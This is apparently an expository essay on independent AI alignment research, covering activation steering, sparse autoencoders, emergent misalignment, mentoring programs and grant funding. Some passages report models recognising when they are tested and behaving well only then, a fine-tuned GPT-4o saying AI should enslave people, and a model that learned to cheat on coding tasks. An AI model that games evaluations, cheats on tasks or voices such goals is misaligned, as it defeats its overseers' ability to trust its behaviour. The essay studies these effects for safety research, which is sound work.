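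### Steering a model with two prompts

Each layer of a language model represents every word, or piece of a word, in a prompt as a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is running. Alex Turner, whose theorem about power had gone through LessWrong's annual review, developed an early version with five colleagues.

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model separately on the words "Love" and "Hate" and recorded the activations at one layer each time. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get a steering vector, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added the result to the activations for a new prompt. If the layer had only two numbers, (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate", the steering vector would be (2, −1). At strength 5, it would add 10 to the new prompt's first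 number and subtract 5 from its second.

The experiments used GPT-2-XL, which has 1,600 numbers per word at each layer. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the model normally continued with an insult. With the "Love" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Another experiment tested a vector for weddings at each of the model's 48 layers, generating 200 continuations of a neutral opening each time. At the best layer, over 90% of the continuations mentioned something related to weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector hardly affected the model's answers on almost 30,000 general-knowledge sentences. This was strong evidence that the method could change the topic, but the test used only one prompt and a model that was already four years old.

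Turner, Lisa Thiergart and Ulisse Mini gave their affiliation as SERI MATS, the earlier name of the MATS mentoring program. Gavin Leech was at the University of Bristol and Arb Research. Only David Udell and Monte MacDiarmid described themselves as independent. Academic researchers had already found steering vectors by a slower method that required training. Turner and colleagues showed that two prompts could be enough to produce one without training. A Harvard group separately developed a similar technique for making models more truthful. Given the earlier academic work and the Harvard group's work, the general idea would probably have spread without the alignment forums.

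In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, extended the method to a chatbot by averaging the differences over many pairs of examples. In 2025 Anthropic used steering to test a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the model had become increasingly aware during training of when it was being tested. It might therefore have behaved well only because it recognized the test. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and looked at how its behaviour changed. Anthropic did this again with a model in 2026.

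Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the best method in the Sonnet work was a vector made from a single pair of prompts. So a technique that outsiders had tried on an old public model was useful two years later on one of the most capable models. More controversially, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said it might use steering vectors, among other methods, to make the model less helpful to people building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did so without notifying users and has since modified this limit.

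Later tests of steering vectors have been less favourable. A vector might work because it represents the intended concept, or because any change of that size would disturb the model. *SteerCheck* (2026) tries to distinguish these by comparing changes that affect the model's output equally strongly. In a test on freely written answers, a vector meant to make models more truthful and less inclined to flatter passed on a DeepSeek model but not on a Qwen model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that telling a model it was not being tested worked better than steering vectors. If a vector only partly removes a model's awareness of being tested, good behaviour under steering is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

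### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Steering requires someone to choose the concept first. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the concepts a model uses without anyone specifying them in advance. Interpreting individual neurons doesn't work well, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

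For example, a network with two neurons could represent three concepts by giving each its own direction: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Neither neuron corresponds to a single concept, but both neurons' values show which concept is present, as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of such directions and rebuilds each activation from them. Its training minimizes

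(error in the rebuilt activation)² + *α* × (total strength of the directions used)

where *α* sets how much the second term matters. Suppose the activation is (1, 0). Using A at strength 1 rebuilds it exactly. So does using A at strength 2 with B and C at strength 1 each, because B and C together cancel half of A. The first answer has a total strength of 1 and the second has 4, so training favours the simpler answer.

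Anthropic published evidence for superposition in small artificial networks in 2022. In response, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested a sparse autoencoder on artificial data for which they knew the right directions. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report posted on the alignment forums, found that the method recovered those directions but struggled on real models. Conjecture kept the code private, so other people rebuilt the experiment and released their version with *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated it. Forum posts ought to be checked this way, and people could check this one because the experiment needed few resources and had a known answer.

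Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, then applied the method to two of the Pythia models. To measure how understandable a direction was, they had GPT-4 describe the text that activated it, then use that description to predict how strongly other text would activate it. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. One direction, for words beginning with W, scored 0.55, and another, supposedly for actions, scored −0.11. On average, the directions scored higher than individual neurons and standard statistical alternatives, although the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

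In a more direct test, the researchers removed a direction that responded to apostrophes. This mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". The result is good evidence that the model used the direction in the way its description suggested.

Hoagy Cunningham was affiliated with EleutherAI and MATS, Aidan Ewart with EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and Logan Riggs with EleutherAI. Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research, a small nonprofit, and Robert Huben listed no affiliation. Anthropic published its own results on a one-layer model soon afterwards and described the outsiders' work as independent. But Bricken, who worked on Anthropic's version, had also commented on Conjecture's report before replicating it. The two efforts ran in parallel, but they shared ideas and both started from a company's research.

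Many groups then built larger autoencoders, but enthusiasm faded in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the original activations, did better. The team published its negative results and gave autoencoder research lower priority.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and finds that results depend heavily on what autoencoders are compared with. In a test of steering which language a model answers in, using the original activations scored 84.5 and using autoencoder directions scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. The review also describes experiments in which autoencoders got similar average interpretability scores on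 randomly scrambled models and trained ones. That makes the scores from 2023 less convincing, though it doesn't affect the apostrophe test.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that researchers should keep trying to get sparse autoencoders right, even though they didn't help his own work. One reason is that an autoencoder may find something unexpected, while a probe can find only what it was trained to find. Anthropic still uses autoencoders, including when it examined misbehaviour by Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The outsiders' results were cumulative because others used and extended them, and found where the method failed.

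### A surprise from training on bad code

Outsiders found emergent misalignment before the companies did. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave people. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

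In a control experiment, the training data was changed so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. So flawed code alone can't explain the effect, and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions seems to matter.

Betley and Owain Evans worked at Truthful AI. Their co-authors came from universities in London, Warsaw and Toronto, the nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk, and the British government's AI Security Institute. One co-author was independent. This was a collaboration between small organizations and academics rather than lone researchers. No company appears to have reported the effect first.

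By the end of the year, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed 17 works on emergent misalignment and estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people were working on it full-time. Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, so studying it took much less compute. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to analyze GPT-4o's activations and found directions resembling characters, including a "toxic persona". Steering the model toward or away from this persona made it more or less misaligned. The review also lists critics, one of whom attributes the effect to models' sensitivity to how prompts are worded.

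### Experiments that outsiders can't run

Betley and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as an online service, but they couldn't see the model's activations, as OpenAI's own staff could. Whether outsiders can run an experiment therefore depends on the kind of access it needs.

| Experiment | Access needed | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a model or train an autoencoder on it | Its weights | Yes, on open models |
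| Give a model further training and question it | Its weights, or a training service | Yes, if the company sells the service |
| Look inside a company's best model | Private weights | Only if the company lets them |
| Change how a company trains its best model | Private weights, training methods and a great deal of computing power | Almost never |

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, now at Anthropic, and colleagues studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks like those in the company's real training. The model also became misaligned in other ways. Outsiders can try similar experiments on open models, but they can't check what happens in Anthropic's own training or repeat its steering tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wrong claims about private models are therefore much harder to catch than those about open models such as Pythia.

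Access programs help outside researchers more with costs than with getting into private models. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged receiving grants, donated computing power and OpenAI credits. EleutherAI and the nonprofit FAR.AI run a program for safety research on the initial training of open models. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a $7.5 million contribution to a British government fund, says that grantees may also get computing resources. None of these programs gives outsiders the weights of a leading private model. Some researchers have gained access by joining a company, as MacDiarmid did, and Alex Turner now works at Google DeepMind.

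In the same announcement, OpenAI says companies are well placed to do research that needs the strongest models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit a company's plans. This division is reasonable on cost, but it leaves out the work that small outside groups have done best. Turner, Cunningham, Betley and their colleagues all ran fairly cheap experiments that other people could repeat. A researcher who takes up conceptual work because the largest models are out of reach gives up that advantage, even though small open models are still good enough for many experiments.

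## Teaching newcomers through mentors

Several of the outsiders behind those experiments, including Lisa Thiergart and Hoagy Cunningham, did the work while affiliated with MATS. Programs like MATS exist because research depends on tacit knowledge. A newcomer can read every post on the Alignment Forum and still not know which problems are worth a year of work, and someone working alone has nobody to learn this from.

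### Do good mentors make good scientists?

Successful scientists tend to have had successful mentors. This could mean that good mentors teach something valuable, or just that the best students choose the best mentors. Assigning students to mentors at random would settle the question, but universities can't do that with people's careers.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to get around this. They combined supervision records with the publications of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They then matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who wouldn't but were similar on eleven measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. Students who graduated before the prize couldn't have known about it. Mentors with equal reputations should attract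 equally able students, so if the future prizewinners' students did better, their mentors probably contributed to their success.

Both groups of students took first jobs at similarly ranked universities. For about ten years, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations than the others (28 a year, compared with 37), and then they overtook them. The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. When Ma and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the students' own citations and co-authors, these ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4. The 1.4 is weak evidence, because its 95% interval runs from about 1.03 to 2.0. But the adjustment may remove part of mentoring's effect, since good mentoring could be why other people cite a student's work.

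The matching can't rule out every other explanation. Perceptive students might choose whichever of two equally cited mentors has better ideas, and prizewinners can nominate their former students for prizes. Ma and colleagues think the mentors passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem and present a result, but they didn't measure it. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Uzzi adds that people pass on this knowledge most fully in person. His data don't show how often mentors and students met, though his claim fits the finding that junior members of remote teams do less conceptual work.

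Students also did better when they studied topics their mentor didn't and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. They did worse when the mentor had many students. If these patterns are causal, the best mentors have time for each student and don't expect students to continue the mentor's research.

Having two different mentors may help too. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists who had trained under one mentor for a doctorate and another afterwards. They compared the words in people's abstracts to estimate how similar their work was, leaving out papers they had written together. They counted trainees as successful if they later trained at least one person themselves, which 60% never did. Successful trainees tended to have mentors whose research differed,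 and to do work that resembled both mentors' research. For example, one mentor might teach a trainee to record brain signals and the other to model them mathematically, and the trainee would then do both.

The paper's title overstates its findings, however. The number of people a mentor had trained predicted a newcomer's success considerably better than any measure of what the mentor wrote about. Each additional person the second mentor had trained per decade was associated with 8.9% higher odds that the newcomer would succeed. The study also counted trainees who left for good jobs in industry as failures.

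*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) covers a larger sample of over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those whose supervisors had different specialities were more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none. A funder who supports many people might accept the risk of varied supervision more easily than a student with one career.

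### How MATS works

MATS staff can't judge every area of alignment research, so they rely on what they call a "chain of trust". Advisors rate prospective mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their own projects. For the winter 2024–25 program, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS had room for about 80. Twelve advisors scored the applicants out of ten, and MATS generally accepted those who averaged seven or more. It also took some who scored between five and seven, to make the research more varied. It ended up with 77 fellows, and a typical fellow shared a mentor with two others.

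At first, MATS kept the advisors' names private to encourage them to be frank. A reader objected that outsiders could not check the advisors' judgement from statistics that left out their names, and MATS later named ten of the twelve.

In summer 2026 the main program lasted twelve weeks, in Berkeley, London or online. Fellows worked out a project with their mentor, wrote a research plan and presented a poster at the end. A research manager met them regularly and helped when a project stalled. According to MATS (2026), about 75% of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. For the extension, fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers who don't know their names assess their work.

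MATS has grown quickly. It had supported more than 500 fellows by January 2026 and made about 120 offers for that summer alone. In autumn it ran a shorter, ten-week program as part of its move to three rounds a year.

### What became of the fellows

MATS's 2024 survey was answered by 72 people, or 46% of the fellows from its first four programs (which implies about 157 fellows in total). Of those who answered, 78% were working in alignment or the related field of AI control, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing independent alignment research. People who had left the field were probably less likely to answer. The share among all fellows would be about 36% if none of the others still worked in the field, and about 90% if all of them did.

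Most respondents (82%) rated their peers as the most valuable part of the program or a significant source of value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The less helpful mentors generally had very little time or little mentoring experience, which fits what Ma and colleagues found about mentors with many students. About two-thirds of respondents (68%) had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post.

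A 2025 survey asked how MATS had helped and received 123 replies. Respondents mentioned greater skill most often (32 times), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skill, but this is true only if the last three answers are combined. A program that mostly supplied references would help its fellows get jobs without improving the field's research, so a more careful survey of this question would be worthwhile.

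MATS said in January 2026 that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded organizations or research teams, including Timaeus. Safety and security are broader than alignment, so the 80% isn't comparable with the 78% from 2024. These numbers don't measure what the fellows would have done without MATS, and many had probably decided to enter the field before they applied.

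### What applications could and couldn't predict

An unusually candid analysis of MATS's admissions appeared online in May 2026 (MATS, 2026). It has no named author, but it uses the program's internal records and recommends changes to the next round, so MATS staff or people working for them almost certainly wrote it.

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. Language models screened the applications and scored those that passed, and about 600 people reached the last stage, where mentors ranked them. About 120 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The fellows had just started when the analysis appeared, so the evidence about performance comes from earlier cohorts.

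| Cohort | How well a coding test predicted admission | Correlation of the test with mentors' later ratings | R² for the application as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 0.34 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The first results column gives the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher on the test than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 would mean the test was no better than chance. R² is the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that the application data explain.

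Applicants with high coding scores were clearly more likely to get in, but MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports almost no relation between those scores and mentors' later ratings of the people admitted. It treats this as significant evidence against using the test. That may be right, but selection alone could produce the same result.

Suppose that applicants' scores for coding and research judgement are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that judgement matters twice as much as coding for research performance. Coding scores would then have a correlation of about 0.45 with performance among all applicants. Now suppose MATS admits everyone whose two scores add up to at least 12. An applicant with 10 for coding needs only 2 for judgement, while one with 4 for coding needs 8. Among the people admitted, better coders therefore tend to have worse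 judgement, and the correlation between coding and performance is exactly zero. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, so to find out whether the test is useful, it would have to admit some people without looking at their scores.

The R² figures are also uncertain because they come from only 57, 67 and 55 fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used at least seven pieces of information about each person in the last two cohorts. Seven irrelevant facts about 55 people would appear to explain about 13% of the variation in their ratings by chance. The lack of ratings for rejected applicants probably lowers the figures. MATS cautiously concludes that applications can identify people who are unlikely to do well, but that ranking the strongest applicants is mostly guesswork.

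The ratings may also be a poor measure of research ability. Mentors score fellows on skill in their subject, how well they carry out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the program's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying factor accounted for 60 to 69% of the variation in these four scores. If the scores were unrelated, the figure would be close to 25%.

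Some fellows may be good at everything, though there is no obvious reason why people committed to a mission should also run experiments well. The other explanation is the halo effect, where a mentor's overall impression of a person influences every score. A mentor may give four eights to a fellow who is quick and pleasant to work with, without thinking much about each question. A fellow who keeps doubting the mentor's whole approach could get four sixes, although such doubts can be useful in conceptual research.

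Asking different people to judge each quality separately would help show which explanation is right. MATS already has separate reviewers score fellows' research plans, and those scores correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts. This could mean that the quality of fellows was stable while the program grew, or that mentors mostly compare fellows with one another.

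### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp takes people with less experience and costs much less. It puts them into project teams under a research lead for a few weeks, and most of the recent camps have been online. In early 2024, it had 130 participants in 26 projects, on subjects from agent foundations to copyright lawsuits, but was close to running out of money.

The camp's organizers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research. Sam Holton led it and worked independently, but Arb Research disclosed that its two directors were former participants with friends in the community, and the organizers could comment on the draft.

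Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* relied mainly on the careers of 101 people from three online camps. Afterwards, 21 of them published on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp projects. Arb then excluded people who already had research experience in related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. This method is better than asking alumni whether they benefited. Still, all the participants were already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight might have published anyway.

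From this, Arb Research estimated that the camp turns 5 to 10% of participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. But with 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the cost could range more widely, from $6,000 to $60,000. For comparison, grants for people to study AI safety on their own averaged $53,000 a year. Arb Research didn't judge the quality of anyone's research because it considered this too difficult. The camp seems to be a cheap way to find new researchers, but nobody has shown how good their work is.

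### Refine

Neither program was designed to produce people with entirely new approaches. In 2022 Conjecture tried to do this with Refine, which its launch announcement described as a three-month paid fellowship in London for aspiring independent conceptual researchers. Adam Shimi, who ran it, wanted more people like Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes, who each had their own agenda. Fellows discussed the alignment problem together, developed their own ideas and got feedback on them, rather than joining an individual mentor's research.

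Five people took part. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi reports that a few weeks after the program ended, two were pursuing their own ideas, though these weren't radically different from existing ones. One was still working out an approach, one had moved into building up the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Shimi scored the result zero out of five by his original standard.

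Shimi blamed several of his own decisions. He had advertised on the websites and chat servers that alignment researchers already used, so he was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. He thought he should have selected more strictly for people who could generate their own ideas and tolerate the difficulty of independent research. He also wished he had started with a survey of existing work and exercises in finding flaws in it. But the participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and several experienced researchers told him that the group understood the problem deeply. All five participants would have highly recommended the program.

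Shimi ended the program after one round, partly because doing it properly would have taken much more work, and partly because MATS was teaching conceptual researchers well and seemed willing to adopt some of his ideas. He had also come to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what needs doing, to the next generation. He preferred to work on that question himself.

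Zero out of five is weak evidence, because even if each participant had a 10% chance of developing a truly new agenda, which would be a remarkable success rate, there would be a 59% chance that none of them did. The program also lasted only three months, and Byrnes took much longer to develop his ideas. Refine shows that a short course can't reliably produce original theorists, but it doesn't show that a longer one would fail. AFFINE, the network that sought money for former MIRI researchers, has since tried an intensive retreat where participants tutor one another and look for new ways to frame the problem.

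### Do mentors narrow the range of ideas?

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the available mentors concentrated on a few existing directions and did little to encourage new ones. MATS's chain of trust could have this effect even if everyone in it acts fairly. In winter 2024–25, only one of the twelve advisors worked on agent foundations, and ten of the 77 fellows were in the track that covered it and several other subjects. Mentors also give more weight to references from AI safety organizations than to other references, which helps people who are already known in the field.

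Mentors may also favour people like themselves. Ma and colleagues cite an older study of 62 productive academics. When naming their most successful students, most chose people whose careers closely resembled their own. If alignment mentors do this too, their ratings would partly measure how much newcomers agree with them.

But mentors can teach judgement without producing copies of themselves. In Ma and colleagues' data, the students who moved away from their mentors' topics did better, and MATS alumni helped found Timaeus, whose mathematics was new to alignment. A mentor with several fellows can also give a small agenda the people it needs to get started, much as Kitcher's laboratory director did by taking graduate students along to a new method.

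Refine's participants had no assigned mentors and still stayed close to established approaches, which is also evidence against blaming mentors for the lack of variety. They had come from the same online communities and read much of the same work, so where a program recruits may matter more than whether it assigns mentors.

Mentoring probably spreads useful skills but somewhat narrows the range of ideas, and the narrowing is a bigger risk in conceptual work because it has so few mentors. The students Ma and colleagues studied had years to learn from a mentor and decades to develop their own research. A fellow who leaves after ten or twelve weeks may have learned the mentor's current project but not the judgement behind it. The longer extension could therefore matter more for originality than the initial program.

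MATS could test some of this by giving a random half of its willing fellows a second mentor from a different agenda, then checking a few years later what both halves worked on and whether others used it. The results on mixed supervision suggest that more of the fellows with two mentors would fail outright, so MATS would have to look at the best outcomes as well as the average. It could also fill its last twenty places by lottery from forty applicants it can't confidently rank, since it says choosing between them is mostly guesswork. Comparing the lottery's winners with its losers would show how much the fellowship itself contributes.

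## Grants to individuals and the pull toward easy problems

Someone who leaves a mentoring program to do research alone needs an income. From 2017 to 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund was one of the main sources of funding. It took applications from anyone and helped pay for Wentworth's work on natural latents. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Grants like these let people work on whatever they think matters most, but they run out quickly, and a researcher who has no results by then may not get another.

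### How the fund chose people

A typical research grant paid someone's living costs for six months or a year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report lists $60,000 for Adam Shimi, who later ran Refine, to spend a year on independent alignment research. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) includes $1,500 of computing time for a newcomer's first technical project and $82,298 for a year of alignment research. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn their forum posts on steering vectors and related work into an academic paper, with help from outside writers.

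Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were part-timers who spent the rest of their week on research, policy or running organizations. When they disagreed about an application, they voted. The fund leaned toward approving a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because grants that everyone mildly likes are less likely to produce an exceptional result. A member of the fund's team guessed that managers wrote out explicit cost-benefit estimates for only 5 to 20% of grants (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023).

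This way of deciding suits conceptual research, since a strange idea can get funded if just one manager is enthusiastic about it. But in a small field, that manager may be a friend of the applicant, or may share assumptions that a sceptic would question. Managers declared conflicts of interest and could withdraw from a vote, which helps when a manager and an applicant are friends, but not when they share the same assumptions.

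There was little follow-up on the grants. Grantees sent progress reports, and Zhang and colleagues describe the results of a few grants they found interesting. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the fund published no further reports of that kind, although it kept adding grants to a public database.

### What became of the early grantees

The most systematic evaluation came from an outsider, Sempere (2021), whose *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reviewed grants from two rounds at least two years after the fund made them. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and judged how the project had gone. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

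| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) went at least as well as expected. The figure could be as high as 74% if all six grants in the last row succeeded. The grants also paid for things like educational videos and a community centre in Moscow, so neither number is a success rate for alignment research. The judgements are also hard to check. Sempere kept nearly all of them private, since a mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

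When Sempere followed up on some of the grantees with no visible results, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Those grantees may have learned a lot, but other researchers can't build on work they can't read. He also noticed that people who had already done similar work did much better. This favours the route Byrnes took, doing research unpaid until a funder notices, which is easier for people with savings or an undemanding job.

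Later evidence is more selective. Zhang and colleagues thought that work on sparse autoencoders by Anthropic and by independent researchers, some of whom the fund had supported, was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed about how much credit the independents deserved, arguing that only Anthropic's results were convincing enough to be worth extending. Zhang, who wrote most of the report, admitted lacking the technical knowledge to settle the disagreement. A funder who can't tell which of two experimental results mattered more will find it even harder to judge a new definition of agency.

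The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded grants fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, and it announced its closure in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's head explained that other funders had entered the field and that the managers had better uses for their time. Grants to individuals had also caused the host charity more legal trouble than grants to organizations, and this had begun to influence which applications the head would consider.

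Individuals can still find money elsewhere. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, but they averaged only about $7,200. EA Funds has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. It also wants to help people start organizations, because it thinks the field has plenty of ways to develop individuals. Hobbhahn (2023) argued for the same priority in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He called independent research a temporary solution for a small group, because few people with a family or an established career will take the risk. He had just founded an organization himself and said that this biased him.

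### Experience and scoring rules

Critics complain that almost no AI safety grantmakers have made grants at a traditional foundation. Such foundations often publish a scoring sheet, so applicants know how many points each achievement is worth and outsiders can dispute the weights. Without one, a grantmaker may favour whatever feels familiar without noticing. The critics add that experience in AI safety doesn't fix this, because funders rarely find out whether a grant reduced the danger from AI.

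The fund's managers, by contrast, thought that good judgement about research comes from years of doing it, and that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work. This is a fair reply about choosing between technical proposals, but it isn't a reason for experts not to write down their criteria. The critics would let a grantmaker override the score, as long as he or she explained why.

Scoring has a drawback in conceptual research, though. A charity can count the homeless people it houses, but when a researcher is trying to define what it means for a system to have goals, the easiest things to count are posts and papers. A fund that gave points for these would reward researchers for picking questions that yield them quickly.

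### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a much larger program with written criteria. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their plans, and announced 60 grants in February 2026. The grants total £27 million, or about £450,000 each, roughly fourteen times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant.

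OpenAI's $7.5 million was about a fifth of the total. OpenAI said its money would pay for more of the projects already under review and would not affect how they were chosen. It wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as models improve.

Most of the named recipients are established academics. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system that checks hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own. Some of the work is conceptual. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that Benjamin Van Roy will develop a general mathematical model of how training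 can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires every applicant to be affiliated with a university, research body, nonprofit or company, so presumably none of the grantees are unaffiliated. A three-person nonprofit could apply, but a lone researcher would first have to find a host organization.

The terms would also be hard on someone without an employer. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the program pays monthly in arrears, after the researcher has reported on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. Assessors look for "clear, tangible outputs" and a track record, and projects should normally last six months to two years. These are sensible ways to protect public money, but they suit a project whose steps the researcher can list in advance better than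 one where the researcher is still looking for the right question.

In February 2026, UK AISI promised another grant round that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### What longer grants do

The best-known evidence on grant terms comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of accomplished US life scientists. One group had funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that supports individual researchers for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The other relied on National Institutes of Health grants, which are shorter, cover a project defined in advance and are hard to renew without results.

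After their appointment, the Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than similar scientists in the other group, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also moved into new topics more often, and published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. These results fit the idea that people with secure funding take bigger risks.

However, Hughes appointments also bring more money and prestige, and the charity may be good at spotting people who are about to do something remarkable. The comparison adjusts for past achievements but can't rule out these explanations. The scientists it covers had already built successful careers, so it is weak evidence about the effect of giving a beginner five years of funding.

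The alignment grants described above are all much shorter than five years. EA Funds describes its new fund as tolerant of failure, and expects most grants to achieve little while a few make up for the rest. But a fund can accept failures across its portfolio and still decline to renew the grant of a researcher whose project failed.

### Why people may drift toward easy problems

Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that this kind of selection had pushed most of the field onto the wrong problems. He compared researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

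Two of his invented characters show how it happens. Alice and Bob leave the same kind of university and get the same kind of short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem in ARC's contest, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets some small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress, and carries on with his funders' support. Nobody has been foolish or dishonest. Bob is clearly making progress on something, but it is very hard to measure whether that progress will help.

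Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 5% of the first group and 60% of the second have visible output, and funders renew only those people. After one year, an average of 2.5 people remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one, so the hard problem's share of researchers has fallen from 50% to about 8%. After three years, it is below 0.1%.

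Longer grants would slow the loss. If funders waited three years before deciding on renewals, and renewed anyone who had produced something in that time, about 7 people (13%) would remain on the hard problem and 47 on the easy one.

If another 50 people start on each problem every year, with one-year grants the numbers settle at about 53 researchers on the hard problem and 125 on the easy one, so the hard problem keeps a 30% share. But 50 of its 53 researchers are in their first year, compared with 50 of the 125 on the easy problem. Hardly anyone stays on the hard problem long enough to learn from earlier failures or teach the next arrivals, and this turnover may hurt cumulative progress more than the fall in the problem's share does.

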